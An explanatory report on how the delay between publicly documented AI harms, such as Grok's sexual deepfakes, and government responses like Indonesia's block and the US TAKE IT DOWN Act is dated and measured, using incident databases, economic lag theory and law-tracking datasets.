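# How long governments take to respond to documented AI harms, and how the delay is measured

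## What a response lag is and why it is measured

A response lag is the time between public evidence that something is causing harm and a government's formal response. For harms from artificial intelligence (AI), it has ranged from days to years. Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, as Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. Grok's sexualised images of real people had begun to draw wide attention about two weeks earlier. The United States took more than seven years to pass a federal law against such images. Deepfakes, AI-made pictures or videos that show real people doing things they never did, reached the press in December 2017. The President signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent, in May 2025.

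The response lag is the time between the start date, the day a harm counts as publicly documented, and the end date, the day a government counts as having responded. Whoever measures the lag has to choose and state a rule for setting each date, and most of the difficulty lies in those two rules.

A government can respond at several levels. It can open a formal inquiry, impose an interim measure (a temporary order or block while an investigation is still running), issue a sanction or final order, enact a law, bring that law into force, and enforce it for the first time. One harm therefore has a separate lag for each level. For sexual deepfakes in the United States, the lag can be counted from 11 December 2017, when *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* (Cole, 2017) described a pornographic video with the face of the actress Gal Gadot. The lag to a federal law is seven years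 and five months. The law's criminal ban took effect on signature, but the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives 19 May 2026 as the date by which online platforms had to have a removal process, so the lag to that requirement is eight years and five months. According to The Washington Times (2026), an Ohio man became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026, six weeks before the platform requirement applied.

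An error in the start date changes all of these lags by the same amount, so it does not affect the gap between two levels. For example, the first conviction came 323 days after signature, regardless of the date chosen for when deepfakes became a documented harm.

The definition of the harm can matter more than the choice of level. Indonesia's block has a lag of about two weeks if the harm is the wave of Grok images that began in late December 2025. If the harm is sexual deepfakes in general, the block came eight years and one month after Cole's article, later than the American law. Other start dates fall between these two, because Grok had been producing explicit images "for some time" before the public noticed, according to The Public's Radio's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images*. Indonesia was faster than the United States in one sense, but that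 comparison sets an interim measure against one product beside a statute against a whole practice.

### Stages of delay

Dividing the delay into four stages shows where the time went, which a total in days or years does not. First, someone in authority notices the harm. Second, a regulator, minister or legislature decides what to do. Third, the decision takes legal effect, sometimes after a transition period. Finally, companies and users change their behaviour. A lag that ends when a law is enacted covers the first two stages, and one that ends when the law comes into force also includes any transition period. None of the response levels measures changed behaviour. A first conviction shows that prosecutors have used the law, but other people may still be breaking it.

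Economists worked out a similar division long before AI was a policy problem. Milton Friedman, in *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, an article of 1948 on how governments might steady the business cycle, split the total lag into three parts:

1. from the need for action to the recognition of that need;
2. from recognition to the taking of action;
3. from the action to its effects.

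Friedman counted the paperwork for a tax change, such as new forms and notices to taxpayers, in the second part of the lag, so that part covers both making the decision and putting it into effect.

Two of Friedman's observations carry over to AI. First, the recognition lag can be negative if a government foresees a problem and acts before it arrives, though Friedman thought little of forecasters and did not expect this to happen often. Second, the delay before action depends heavily on the instrument. A central bank can buy or sell securities at once, while changing taxes takes longer and changing public spending usually takes longest. Friedman also guessed that the tools quickest to use are the slowest to take effect. There is no obvious reason to expect that for AI, since a block on a chatbot is quick to impose and starts to work the same day.

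Friedman preferred automatic reactions, such as benefit payments that rise with unemployment, because they begin without anyone having to recognise a recession. The nearest legal equivalent is a general duty that already exists when a new harm appears. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, could open an investigation into Grok on 12 January 2026 because platforms already had a duty to protect people from illegal content. An official still had to notice the problem, but Parliament did not have to pass a new law first.

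Economists who measured these lags reached very different estimates. Hinshaw (1968), in *The Recognition Pattern of the Federal Open Market Committee*, compared two attempts to measure how quickly the US central bank recognised turns in the economy after 1951. John Kareken and Robert Solow had put the recognition lag at about 8.5 months when a boom ended and three months when a recession ended. Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer found that the lag was negative for two of the three downturns, meaning that the bank had acted before the downturn. Both pairs took their start dates from the same official list of business-cycle turns, but they chose their end dates differently. Kareken and Solow looked for a change of trend in the volume of assets that banks were able to hold. Brunner and Meltzer read the bank's record of its own decisions and scored each one between +1, for decisive easing, and −1,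 for decisive tightening.

Hinshaw objected to both methods because the bank sometimes changed policy for reasons unrelated to the business cycle, which made a policy change poor evidence of what the bank had recognised. Hinshaw instead used the committee's minutes, which had recently become available. Dating responses to AI harms raises the same problem, because a law passed after a harm is not always a response to it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, is only partly a response to deepfakes. It covers authentic intimate images as well as AI forgeries, and American states had been legislating against the non-consensual sharing of authentic images for about twelve years when it passed.

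*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) adapts the idea to robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. It separates observational lag (the time until the effects of such machines become visible), institutional lag (the time from a verified signal to a substantive response) and distributive lag (the time until support reaches the workers or regions affected). A response ends the institutional lag if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The rule is usable but broad, since opening a review and changing the law both end the lag. Using separate response levels distinguishes between these two outcomes.

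### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

People expect long lags partly because of the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than law and institutions can adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, contrasts AI systems that improve markedly from month to month with major legislation that takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. It gives the example of rules that decide which models need extra risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by using more computing power while it is answering, which a threshold on training does not capture.

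People complained that law lags behind technology long before modern AI, and one common remedy is to write laws that name no particular technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses doubted that careful drafting could solve the problem once technology starts to change. On that account, what matters is whether the legal system as a whole keeps treating different technologies fairly and effectively.

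The Collingridge dilemma is about knowledge and power more than speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Businesses have invested and users have formed habits, so both have reasons to resist change.

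The Collingridge dilemma differs from the pacing problem, although Adam Thierer's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) treats it as more or less a restatement. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would have solved the pacing problem, but in the early years of a technology it would still not know what to put in the law.

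Collingridge thought control was still possible and proposed remedies for the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes, and making decisions that are easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma and neglect these remedies. A long lag does less damage when decisions are easy to reverse.

Rules often trail behind innovation, but they can catch up. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, notes that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and that control later caught up for cars and many other sources of pollution. The article counts late control as a success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also finds that societies manage risks better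 when they already understand how the harm comes about, even if the technology is new. Sexual deepfakes seem to fit that description, since legislators knew what non-consensual images do to people before AI could make them. The American delay is therefore hard to blame on ignorance, and more probably comes from difficulty imposing controls.

### What measurement adds

Neither idea specifies how long the lag is. "Law is slower than technology" would be true whether the typical lag were six weeks or sixteen years, though the practical difference is large. With dated lags, researchers can ask whether governments are getting faster, which instruments are quick, and whether the time is spent noticing a harm or deciding what to do about it. They can also compare the lags with the speed at which AI itself changes. Dated lags can also be evidence against the general claims. In January 2026, three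 governments acted on Grok within three days of one another, which is not what one would expect from the pacing problem in its simple form.

Readers can infer very little about the quality of a response from its lag. Indonesia acted quickly, but it blocked only one chatbot in one country. The Ohio man convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, so losing any single product probably would not have stopped him. That Act was slower to arrive than Indonesia's block but reaches much further, because it requires platforms across the country to take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request. However, the Congressional Research Service notes complaints that the removal rules are too broad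 and could lead platforms to delete lawful material.

Some scholars reject the assumption that a shorter lag is better. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, disputes the common view that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, and treats hasty law as the greater threat to the future. Whether or not it is right, a lag measures only how long a response took, not whether the delay was justified. A regulator that waits six months for better evidence has the same lag as one that ignores a problem for six months.

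Response lags are also limited by coverage. Liu points out that a government may respond quickly to everything it can see but see only a small share of what is going on. Harms that no government has responded to have no end date, and leaving them out of an average makes governments look faster than they are. A lag also doesn't show that the government's response changed anything. xAI restricted Grok's image tools to paying users in the same week as the Indonesian block, after a public backlash. No order had yet required this change, and critics said it did not fully solve the problem.

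### Binding rules, voluntary rules and incident databases

Binding rules are legal duties that an authority can enforce with penalties or orders. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, a person who publishes a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent risks up to two years in prison, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against platforms that fail to remove such images. Voluntary rules are commitments, standards or guidance that carry no legal penalty, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. The lag to the first binding rule can be years longer than the lag to the first voluntary rule for the same harm, so anyone reporting a lag has to state which kind of rule they used as the endpoint.

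Researchers often take the other date in the calculation from incident databases, which are public collections of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, compiled mostly from news reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs one of them. It has at least two entries on the Grok episode: *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Harmful Deepfake Content* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action* (2026). Each describes both the harm and the government response. The entries are dated 7 and 8 January, but both mention a block that began on 10 January. Using either entry's date as the response date would therefore place Indonesia's action two or three days too early.

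## Dating the moment a harm became publicly known

The two Grok entries probably have early dates because of how the OECD builds its database. Its software keeps adding articles to a record for four days after an event, so a record dated 7 January can mention a block that began on 10 January. All three main incident databases have similar quirks, which affect any start date a researcher takes from them.

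### How the databases collect and merge records

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost fully automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models discard the groups that do not concern AI harms and sort the rest into incidents, where an AI system led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. A model then compares each new record with the ten most similar old ones to determine whether to merge them.

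The OECD's process runs daily on events between one and four days old. Articles that appear later are likely to be recorded as separate events, so a lawsuit filed months after a harm may look like a new incident. The OECD has used this process only since November 2024 and is still re-labelling older records, which it selected with a different method. In April 2026 its site listed about 14,557 incidents and hazards.

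The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on human editors. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began work on it in late 2018 (McGregor 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). Members of the public submit news stories, court filings and other documents, known as reports. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to attach every report about the same event to a single incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors add the regulator's notice to the original incident. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*).

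The third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), includes controversies as well as harms. Its editors also work by hand from public sources (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026). *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,478 entries from it. AIAAIC has been the least useful of the three for dating. When *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) compared the fields in each database, AIAAIC gave only a year, while the AIID had beginning and ending dates. If only the year of a start date is known, the measured lag can be wrong by almost twelve months.

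Adding the three databases' totals together would count many incidents two or three times. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the duplicates and removed AIM records in which no harm had occurred, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined, and 6,129 appeared only in AIM. They then matched 1,901 of the incidents to the financial filings of the companies involved. For 1,036 of the matched incidents, the records gave a date on which the harm began. For the other 865, almost half, the only date available was the one under which the database listed the incident.

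### Four dates for one harm

A harm has at least four dates: the day it happened, the day of the first news report, the day an editor or a program entered it in a database, and the day a public authority recognised it. Atherton and McGregor warn that dates like these can be months or years apart.

The date on an AIID incident is normally the day of the harmful event. If editors cannot establish that day, they work down a ranked list:

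1. the first harm in an ongoing episode;
2. the earliest event in a connected series;
3. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation;
4. the first public report of the harm;
5. the publication date of the source they started from.

This list can make a response lag look too long or too short. The event often happens before anyone outside knows of it, so starting from that day makes the lag too long. Falling back to an investigation date can make the lag far too short. It is zero if editors date an incident by the opening of a government inquiry and a researcher counts the same inquiry as the response. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to explain such choices in a note, but a researcher would have to read each one.

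Early deepfakes show how far apart the four dates can be. The first deepfake incident that Abraham and colleagues took from the AIID dates from March 2017. Cole's article followed that December. The database did not exist until late 2018, so neither case can have been entered before then. Official recognition came by September 2019, when Texas had a deepfake law.

The first public report is the natural choice of the four dates for measuring a response lag, since a government can hardly respond to a harm that nobody has reported. The reporting delay is the gap between the event and that report, or between the event and the database entry. Liu proposes tracking this delay as a separate indicator called "reporting latency".

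Deepfake incidents from before 2019 were often reported several years after they happened, because people found them in retrospect. For incidents after 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median reporting delay of one day and a mean of 17 days. A researcher who measures government response from the day of the event would therefore find lags years longer for old harms than for new ones. Governments would appear to be getting faster even if legislatures took as long as before to act once a harm was in the news.

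### Rules for choosing the start date

The first public report of a single case is a defensible start date, but that case may be isolated. A researcher could instead wait for the first peer-reviewed evidence, a set number of incidents, or a sustained rise in incidents. The table applies these rules to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, using the President's signature on 19 May 2025 as the end date in every row.

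| Rule | Start date | Lag to enactment |
|---|---|---|
| First known case (earliest deepfake incident in the AIID) | March 2017 | 8 years 2 months |
| First known case (Cole's article) | 11 December 2017 | 7 years 5 months |
| First peer-reviewed evidence (an early candidate) | February 2020 | 5 years 3 months |
| Tenth incident in the AIID | about January 2021 | about 4 years 4 months |
| Sustained rise, adjusted for media attention and available tools | March 2022 | 3 years 2 months |
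| Sustained rise, raw counts | January 2023 | 2 years 4 months |
| Hundredth incident in the AIID | about December 2023 | about 1 year 5 months |

The longest lag is almost six times the shortest, for the same harm and the same law. The AIID rows use the 296 deepfake incidents that Abraham and colleagues collected for March 2017 to September 2025. These include fraud and political fakes as well as sexual images, and they exclude incidents missing from the database. If only sexual deepfakes were counted, the tenth incident would come later and the lag would be shorter.

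The dates of the tenth and hundredth incidents are estimates from average rates. The database records about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month up to June 2020, 0.3 a month up to September 2021, 0.7 a month up to the end of 2022, and 6.7 a month over the next two years. These rates give roughly eight incidents by June 2020 and 23 by the end of 2022. Because the rates are rounded, the tenth incident could have occurred at any time between mid-2020 and autumn 2021.

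The main advantage of counting from the first known case is that it needs no threshold. But few people would expect a legislature to act on one video, and editors may add an older case at any time, which moves the date back and lengthens the lag.

Peer-reviewed evidence is a higher standard, but studies take months or years to carry out and publish. The rule must also specify what a study has to show. The February 2020 date comes from an experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, who found that a political deepfake left viewers uncertain more often than it deceived them. That is evidence of a harm, but not the one the TAKE IT DOWN Act addresses. A rule requiring peer-reviewed evidence about sexual deepfakes would probably give a later start date.

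If a harm counts as publicly known once a database reaches a set number of incidents, the measured lag depends on the number and the database. Moving from the tenth incident to the hundredth shortens the lag by about three years. AIM is several times larger than the AIID and sometimes splits one story into several events, so it would reach any given number sooner. AIID counts for earlier years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). A researcher who uses this rule should therefore state the number, the database and the download date.

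A sustained rise comes closest to what most people would call a growing problem, but news coverage may be growing rather than the harm. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) found about 20 AIM incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. Yet *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), an OECD conference talk, reported that incidents had stayed stable as a share of all AI-related events in the news. The date of a rise also depends on technical choices. Abraham and colleagues put the main break for deepfakes at March 2022, but one of their checks moved it back to September 2021, and a finer division of the same series put the jump at January 2023.

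For an early law, the lag can be positive or negative depending on the dating rule. Texas's SB 751, of September 2019, has a lag of about one year and nine months counted from Cole's article, minus five months from the February 2020 experiment, and minus two and a half years from March 2022. Friedman expected negative lags where a government foresees a problem. Deepfakes were already in the news when Texas acted, so its negative lags are due more to how demanding the rules are than to foresight. Reporting the lag under both an early and a late rule would at least show readers the range.

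### Testing news-based dates against official records

For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues could check how well news-based records follow real events, because California requires every company that tests the vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days. The companies must also report the miles they drive. Official counts like these are very rare for AI harms.

One study of 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025 and covered by 565 reports, found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. A minority of very late reports accounts for much of that, since the curve fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days. The mean excludes delays of more than five years, which the study treated as invalid, and it may include follow-up stories, because the incidents average more than seven reports each. The 170-day figure is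 therefore a weak estimate of how long the public waited for the first story, and too weak to subtract mechanically from a response lag.

They tried to recover the true pattern of harm by correcting the counts in three steps, borrowed from the way health agencies track disease.

The first correction accounts for the delay before incidents reach the database. If past experience suggests that only half of a month's incidents have been added so far, the correction doubles that month's count. It is applied to the last six months of the vehicle series and the last four months of the deepfake series.

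The second adjustment is for exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm. For vehicles, dividing incidents by miles driven gave 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles between December 2020 and November 2024, or about 1.7 per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat and the rate per mile drifted down, but neither trend was statistically significant. Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so the substitute was the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each star's weight halved every two years.

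The third is for media attention. They judged that bursts of coverage after vehicle accidents were too short to need correcting. For deepfakes they used Google searches for the word and combined everything in one equation, where *t* is time:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁*t* + b₂*t*² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

Excess risk here means the gap between the logarithms of the observed and expected counts. An algorithm then searched for months in which the average gap shifted and identified a break in March 2022. Because the equation already includes a time trend, the break marks a departure from that trend, not simply the month in which deepfakes became common. The estimated effect of searches was large but uncertain. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches was associated with 88% more incidents (p = 0.12).

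The corrected series was meant to show which of six phases a harm had reached:

1. no evidenced occurrence;
2. rare occurrence;
3. rapid expansion, with no effective controls;
4. endemic and unmitigated, meaning persistently high;
5. endemic and mitigated, meaning persistent but less frequent and less severe;
6. rare and mitigated.

The vehicle data could not establish when harms moved from rare occurrence to rapid expansion, which would be a reasonable start date for a response lag. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database never had more than four vehicle incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, and shifting one by up to six months did not produce a significant match. When Abraham and colleagues assigned phases to each series separately, the phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with the 10%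 expected by chance.

Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended its operations in October 2023, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But in the AI Incident Database (AIID), risk appeared to rise, because the suspension was big news.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIID because its 75 incidents include accidents outside California, incidents involving Tesla cars under human supervision and a dispute over Tesla's marketing. Still, a researcher dating a sustained rise would normally have no better data. Abraham and colleagues concluded that neither their model nor similar ones could determine the phase of a harm without help, and that people who know the technology should make the final decision.

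They demonstrated this by doing it themselves. They set aside the Tesla cases, kept to California, and read the reports to see when companies had started or stopped operating. They identified Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They judged that these events marked two of the most important shifts in the official record. But they had already seen that record and did not test an independent panel, so the evidence that the models fail is much stronger than the evidence that experts succeed.

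Classifying deepfakes also required judgment. Under the six-phase rules, the period after March 2022 counted as "endemic and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues preferred "unmitigated", because nobody had shown that any intervention had reduced the risk at a structural level. Such labels can spread quickly. Four days after a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", *The Guardian* ran a story that described the post as a study.

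### Which way the biases push the lag

All three databases depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), news-based records over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent slow, diffuse ones. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), the researcher Simon Mylius gives privacy and the erosion of rights as examples of harms that seem minor individually but are serious in total. Such a harm gets a late start date, which shortens its measured lag, or no start date at all. Leaving it out probably shortens the average lag too, because governments have less reason to respond quickly to a harm that nobody is writing about.

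*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts AIM reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a shrinking share of coverage. A rule that requires a sustained rise in coverage could date a harm in one of those themes too late, which again shortens the measured lag.

Language and geography can bias the measured delay in either direction. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, well-known companies and reporting in English. If a harm began somewhere with little English-language coverage, its recorded start will be late and the local government will look faster than it was. If a researcher instead applies one global start date to every country, governments will look slower than they were wherever the harm arrived later. Indonesia's lag of eight years and one month from Cole's article is partly an effect of this, since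 a story in the American press is weak evidence of when the harm reached Indonesia.

Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count of harms means little without a count of the opportunities for harm. If reported harms double, the systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or reporting may have improved. For deepfakes, there is no agreed denominator. It could be the number of fake files, the number of people who see them, or the number of settings in which a fake could do damage. Employers do not have to say when AI helped screen a job applicant. In health care, one could count every model output, every decision a clinician makes with the model's help, or every patient visit in which it was running, and each would give a different rate.

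Other fields have not fully solved this either. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that NASA's long-running system for voluntary aviation reports cannot show how often incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common.

In the one worked example, on deepfakes, ignoring exposure and media attention would have shortened the measured lag, because the break adjusted for them came about ten months before the surge in raw counts. In general, one would expect missing data on use to lengthen the lag under any rule based on counts, because growing use pushes the count over the threshold even when the technology is no more dangerous than before. Measuring the lag from the first known case avoids the problem. How much the rate should matter is also debatable, since a government has more reason to act if twice as many people suffer because twice as many people use a product, even though the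 rate per user is unchanged.

Companies often know about a harm before the public does, but they had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues examined. McGregor blames liability law, because a company that keeps an honest record of the harm its product does may have to give that record to the lawyers suing it. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. Measuring from the first public report therefore understates how long a harm continued after someone who could stop it knew about it. The first public report is arguably still the right starting point for judging governments, because officials cannot act on what a company keeps to itself.

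Dating a harm from the first news story understates the government's delay when officials knew about the harm before the public did. McGregor says that governments have mostly avoided collecting AI incidents, partly because the data could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. But the EU's AI Act now provides for confidential reports of serious incidents to regulators. If a regulator received such a report, did nothing for six months, and then acted within a week of the first news story, its measured lag would be one week.

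## Dating the moment a government responded

A government's response is usually easier to date than the start of a harm, because regulators, courts and legislatures date their records. It is harder to decide which official act counts as a response, and whether it was a response to that harm.

### The record for each response level

| Response level | Date to use | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
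| Formal inquiry | Day the authority opened the case | Regulator's case page or announcement |
| Interim measure | Day the temporary order or block took effect | The order, or the regulator's notice of it |
| Sanction or order | Day of the decision, judgment or settlement | Regulator's decision or court docket |
| Law enacted | Day of final approval, such as a president's signature | Bill history or official journal |
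| Law in force | Day each duty began to apply | The law's own start dates, plus any later amendments |
| First enforcement | Day of the first charge, penalty or conviction (state which) | Court docket, or announcement by a prosecutor or regulator |

A court docket is a dated list of the filings and rulings in a case. Governments publish new rules in an official journal, such as the US Federal Register.

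A single decision can reach two levels of response, such as an inquiry and an interim measure, so the lags to both end on the same date. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation and ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, OpenAI blocked access from Italy, corrected several violations and restored the service that spring, while the investigation continued. The lag to a final decision therefore had not ended when the service returned.

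A researcher dating a sanction often has to choose between the start and the end of a court case. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over recruiting software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the two sides later settled. The settlement is the better date for the sanction. The lawsuit shows that an authority had acted, but it was only an accusation, so it fits better with formal inquiries.

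Published lists of such cases rarely give either date precisely. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) includes the iTutorGroup case among 15 civil enforcement actions found by searching Google and several legal databases, but it gives only the year of each. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) measures disputes in whole years. It lists eight years for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and zero for Clearview AI's withdrawal from Canada, which could mean three days or eleven months.

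Judges' written opinions have exact dates and are easy to search. For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) collected 559 opinions in AI disputes from GovInfo, the US government's document site. But an opinion may come long after the lawsuit began, and a case that settles early may never produce one.

First enforcement is the hardest level to assign a date to, because the researcher has to establish that there was no earlier case. The date also depends on whether the researcher counts the first charge or the first conviction. Prosecutors charged the Ohio man under the TAKE IT DOWN Act before he was convicted, so the lag to the first charge is shorter. Many public trackers record which laws passed, but *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, a catalogue of sites that follow AI policy, lists enforcement actions and their outcomes as a gap in coverage.

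### Datasets of AI laws

The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) collects laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI, mostly from the United States. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 330 documents at launch, and *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) counted 947. AGORA's staff take the documents' dates from official sources such as Congress.gov, the public record of federal bills.

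Each document in AGORA has a proposed date, a current status and the date it reached that status. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* lists three statuses: proposed, enacted and defunct. "Enacted" includes laws that have yet to take effect, so AGORA records when a law was enacted, but not when it took effect or was enforced. Because each document has only one status, a repealed law should change from "enacted" to "defunct", and the date of repeal would replace the date of enactment. A researcher might recover the lost date from an older release.

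The dates when a measure was proposed and enacted show how long enactment took. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that several federal measures took more than a year. One of the slowest, at 664 days, was part of a flood forecasting act that sets up a research fellowship and mentions AI as a possible research priority. Another, on AI training for federal purchasing staff, took 445 days.

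These figures are poor estimates of a response lag. They start when someone proposed the measure, so they omit the time spent noticing a problem and drafting a bill. Neither measure is an obvious reply to a harm. The figures also leave out bills that never passed. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used a test set of 99 bills with known outcomes, 61 of which had failed. If a bill was reintroduced, counting from its latest proposal also hides the earlier attempts.

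AGORA aims to include every federal law and regulation on AI since 2020, but its staff collect state and foreign documents only as they come across them. This leaves a large gap, because US states have been passing record numbers of AI-related bills, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. AGORA also excludes general laws, such as those on discrimination or securities, so it will usually have no record of a regulator applying an old law to a new AI harm, even though that may be the fastest response available.

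The Digital Policy Alert, which a Swiss non-profit has run since 2021, is better suited to measuring several response levels. It covers more than 50 jurisdictions, and its staff review each entry and link it to the official source, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Our Story*. It records events, such as the drafting, adoption or implementation of a policy, so one law can have several dates. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Policy Alert (DPA) Activity Tracker* lists 23,243 events and 12,806 policy changes. That averages fewer than two events per change, so some changes have a date for only one step.

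Users of Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* have to check what kind of act they are counting. The tracker gives the status "adopted" to a UNICEF statement of 4 February 2026 on AI-generated sexualised images of children, though the statement called for new criminal laws and created none. Filtering for binding policies should remove such entries. The tracker's regional counts and AGORA's systematic coverage both begin on 1 January 2020, so a researcher relying on them could easily miss the Texas deepfake law of September 2019.

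Researchers need other collections for countries that both datasets cover thinly. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Machado and colleagues (2026) had outside experts help verify the findings for each jurisdiction.

### Which acts end a lag

Under Liu's rule, a lag ends when a government changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers support. Statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The rule includes support because Liu was writing about robots and work, where a government might respond by paying for retraining.

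The rule is easy to apply to voluntary pacts and to bills, neither of which ends a lag. DCO's *Policy Tracker* describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, for example, as a voluntary, non-binding pact with executives from six leading AI companies. Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2025) reported that a member of the Indian parliament introduced a Regulation of Deepfake Bill on 5 December 2025. The bill's proposed criminal penalties bind nobody until parliament passes it.

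Liu defines governance lag as the delay before an institutional response "able to address its consequences", but the rule lets a regulator end the lag by opening a review, even one it later drops. Using separate response levels removes this problem. Several other kinds of act are harder to classify.

*Guidance on an existing law.* A regulator might publish guidance on how the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to racially discriminatory AI. The guidance does not change the legal duty, so under Liu's rule the lag continues. But the guidance may be the first notice companies get that the regulator considers their products covered, and it could change more behaviour than a new law that nobody enforces. It seems best to record guidance as a voluntary response with its own end date, and to end the lag to a formal response when the regulator opens a case.

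Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. He brought a private case, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. If any new enforceable duty counts as a government response, the ruling ends the lag, even though no regulator or minister had noticed the harm and decided to act.

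Counting private suits would also change what the lag measures. In Yu and Hutson's analysis, which left out cases where AI was merely a tool in the court process, individuals were the plaintiffs in 44% of the opinions, companies in 40% and government bodies in 6%. An average that included all of them would mostly measure how quickly people and companies sue. Private rulings therefore need their own category, though there is a stronger case for counting a higher court's ruling as a government response if it sets a precedent for other companies.

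A law that has been enacted but is not yet in force has not changed anyone's enforceable duties, so under a strict reading of Liu's rule, the lag continues until the law takes effect. But companies may begin to comply before then. Reporting separate lags to enactment and to entry into force avoids having to choose between the two dates. The TAKE IT DOWN Act needs two in-force dates because its criminal ban took effect a year before its duties for platforms.

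A law has an in-force date only once it takes effect, because a government can postpone or repeal it before then. The EU's AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed its main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, so those duties have no in-force date yet. If a legislature repeals a law after it takes effect, both lags stand, because the response has already happened. If it repeals the law earlier, the harm becomes a censored case at the in-force level, meaning that no response to it had taken effect when observation ended.

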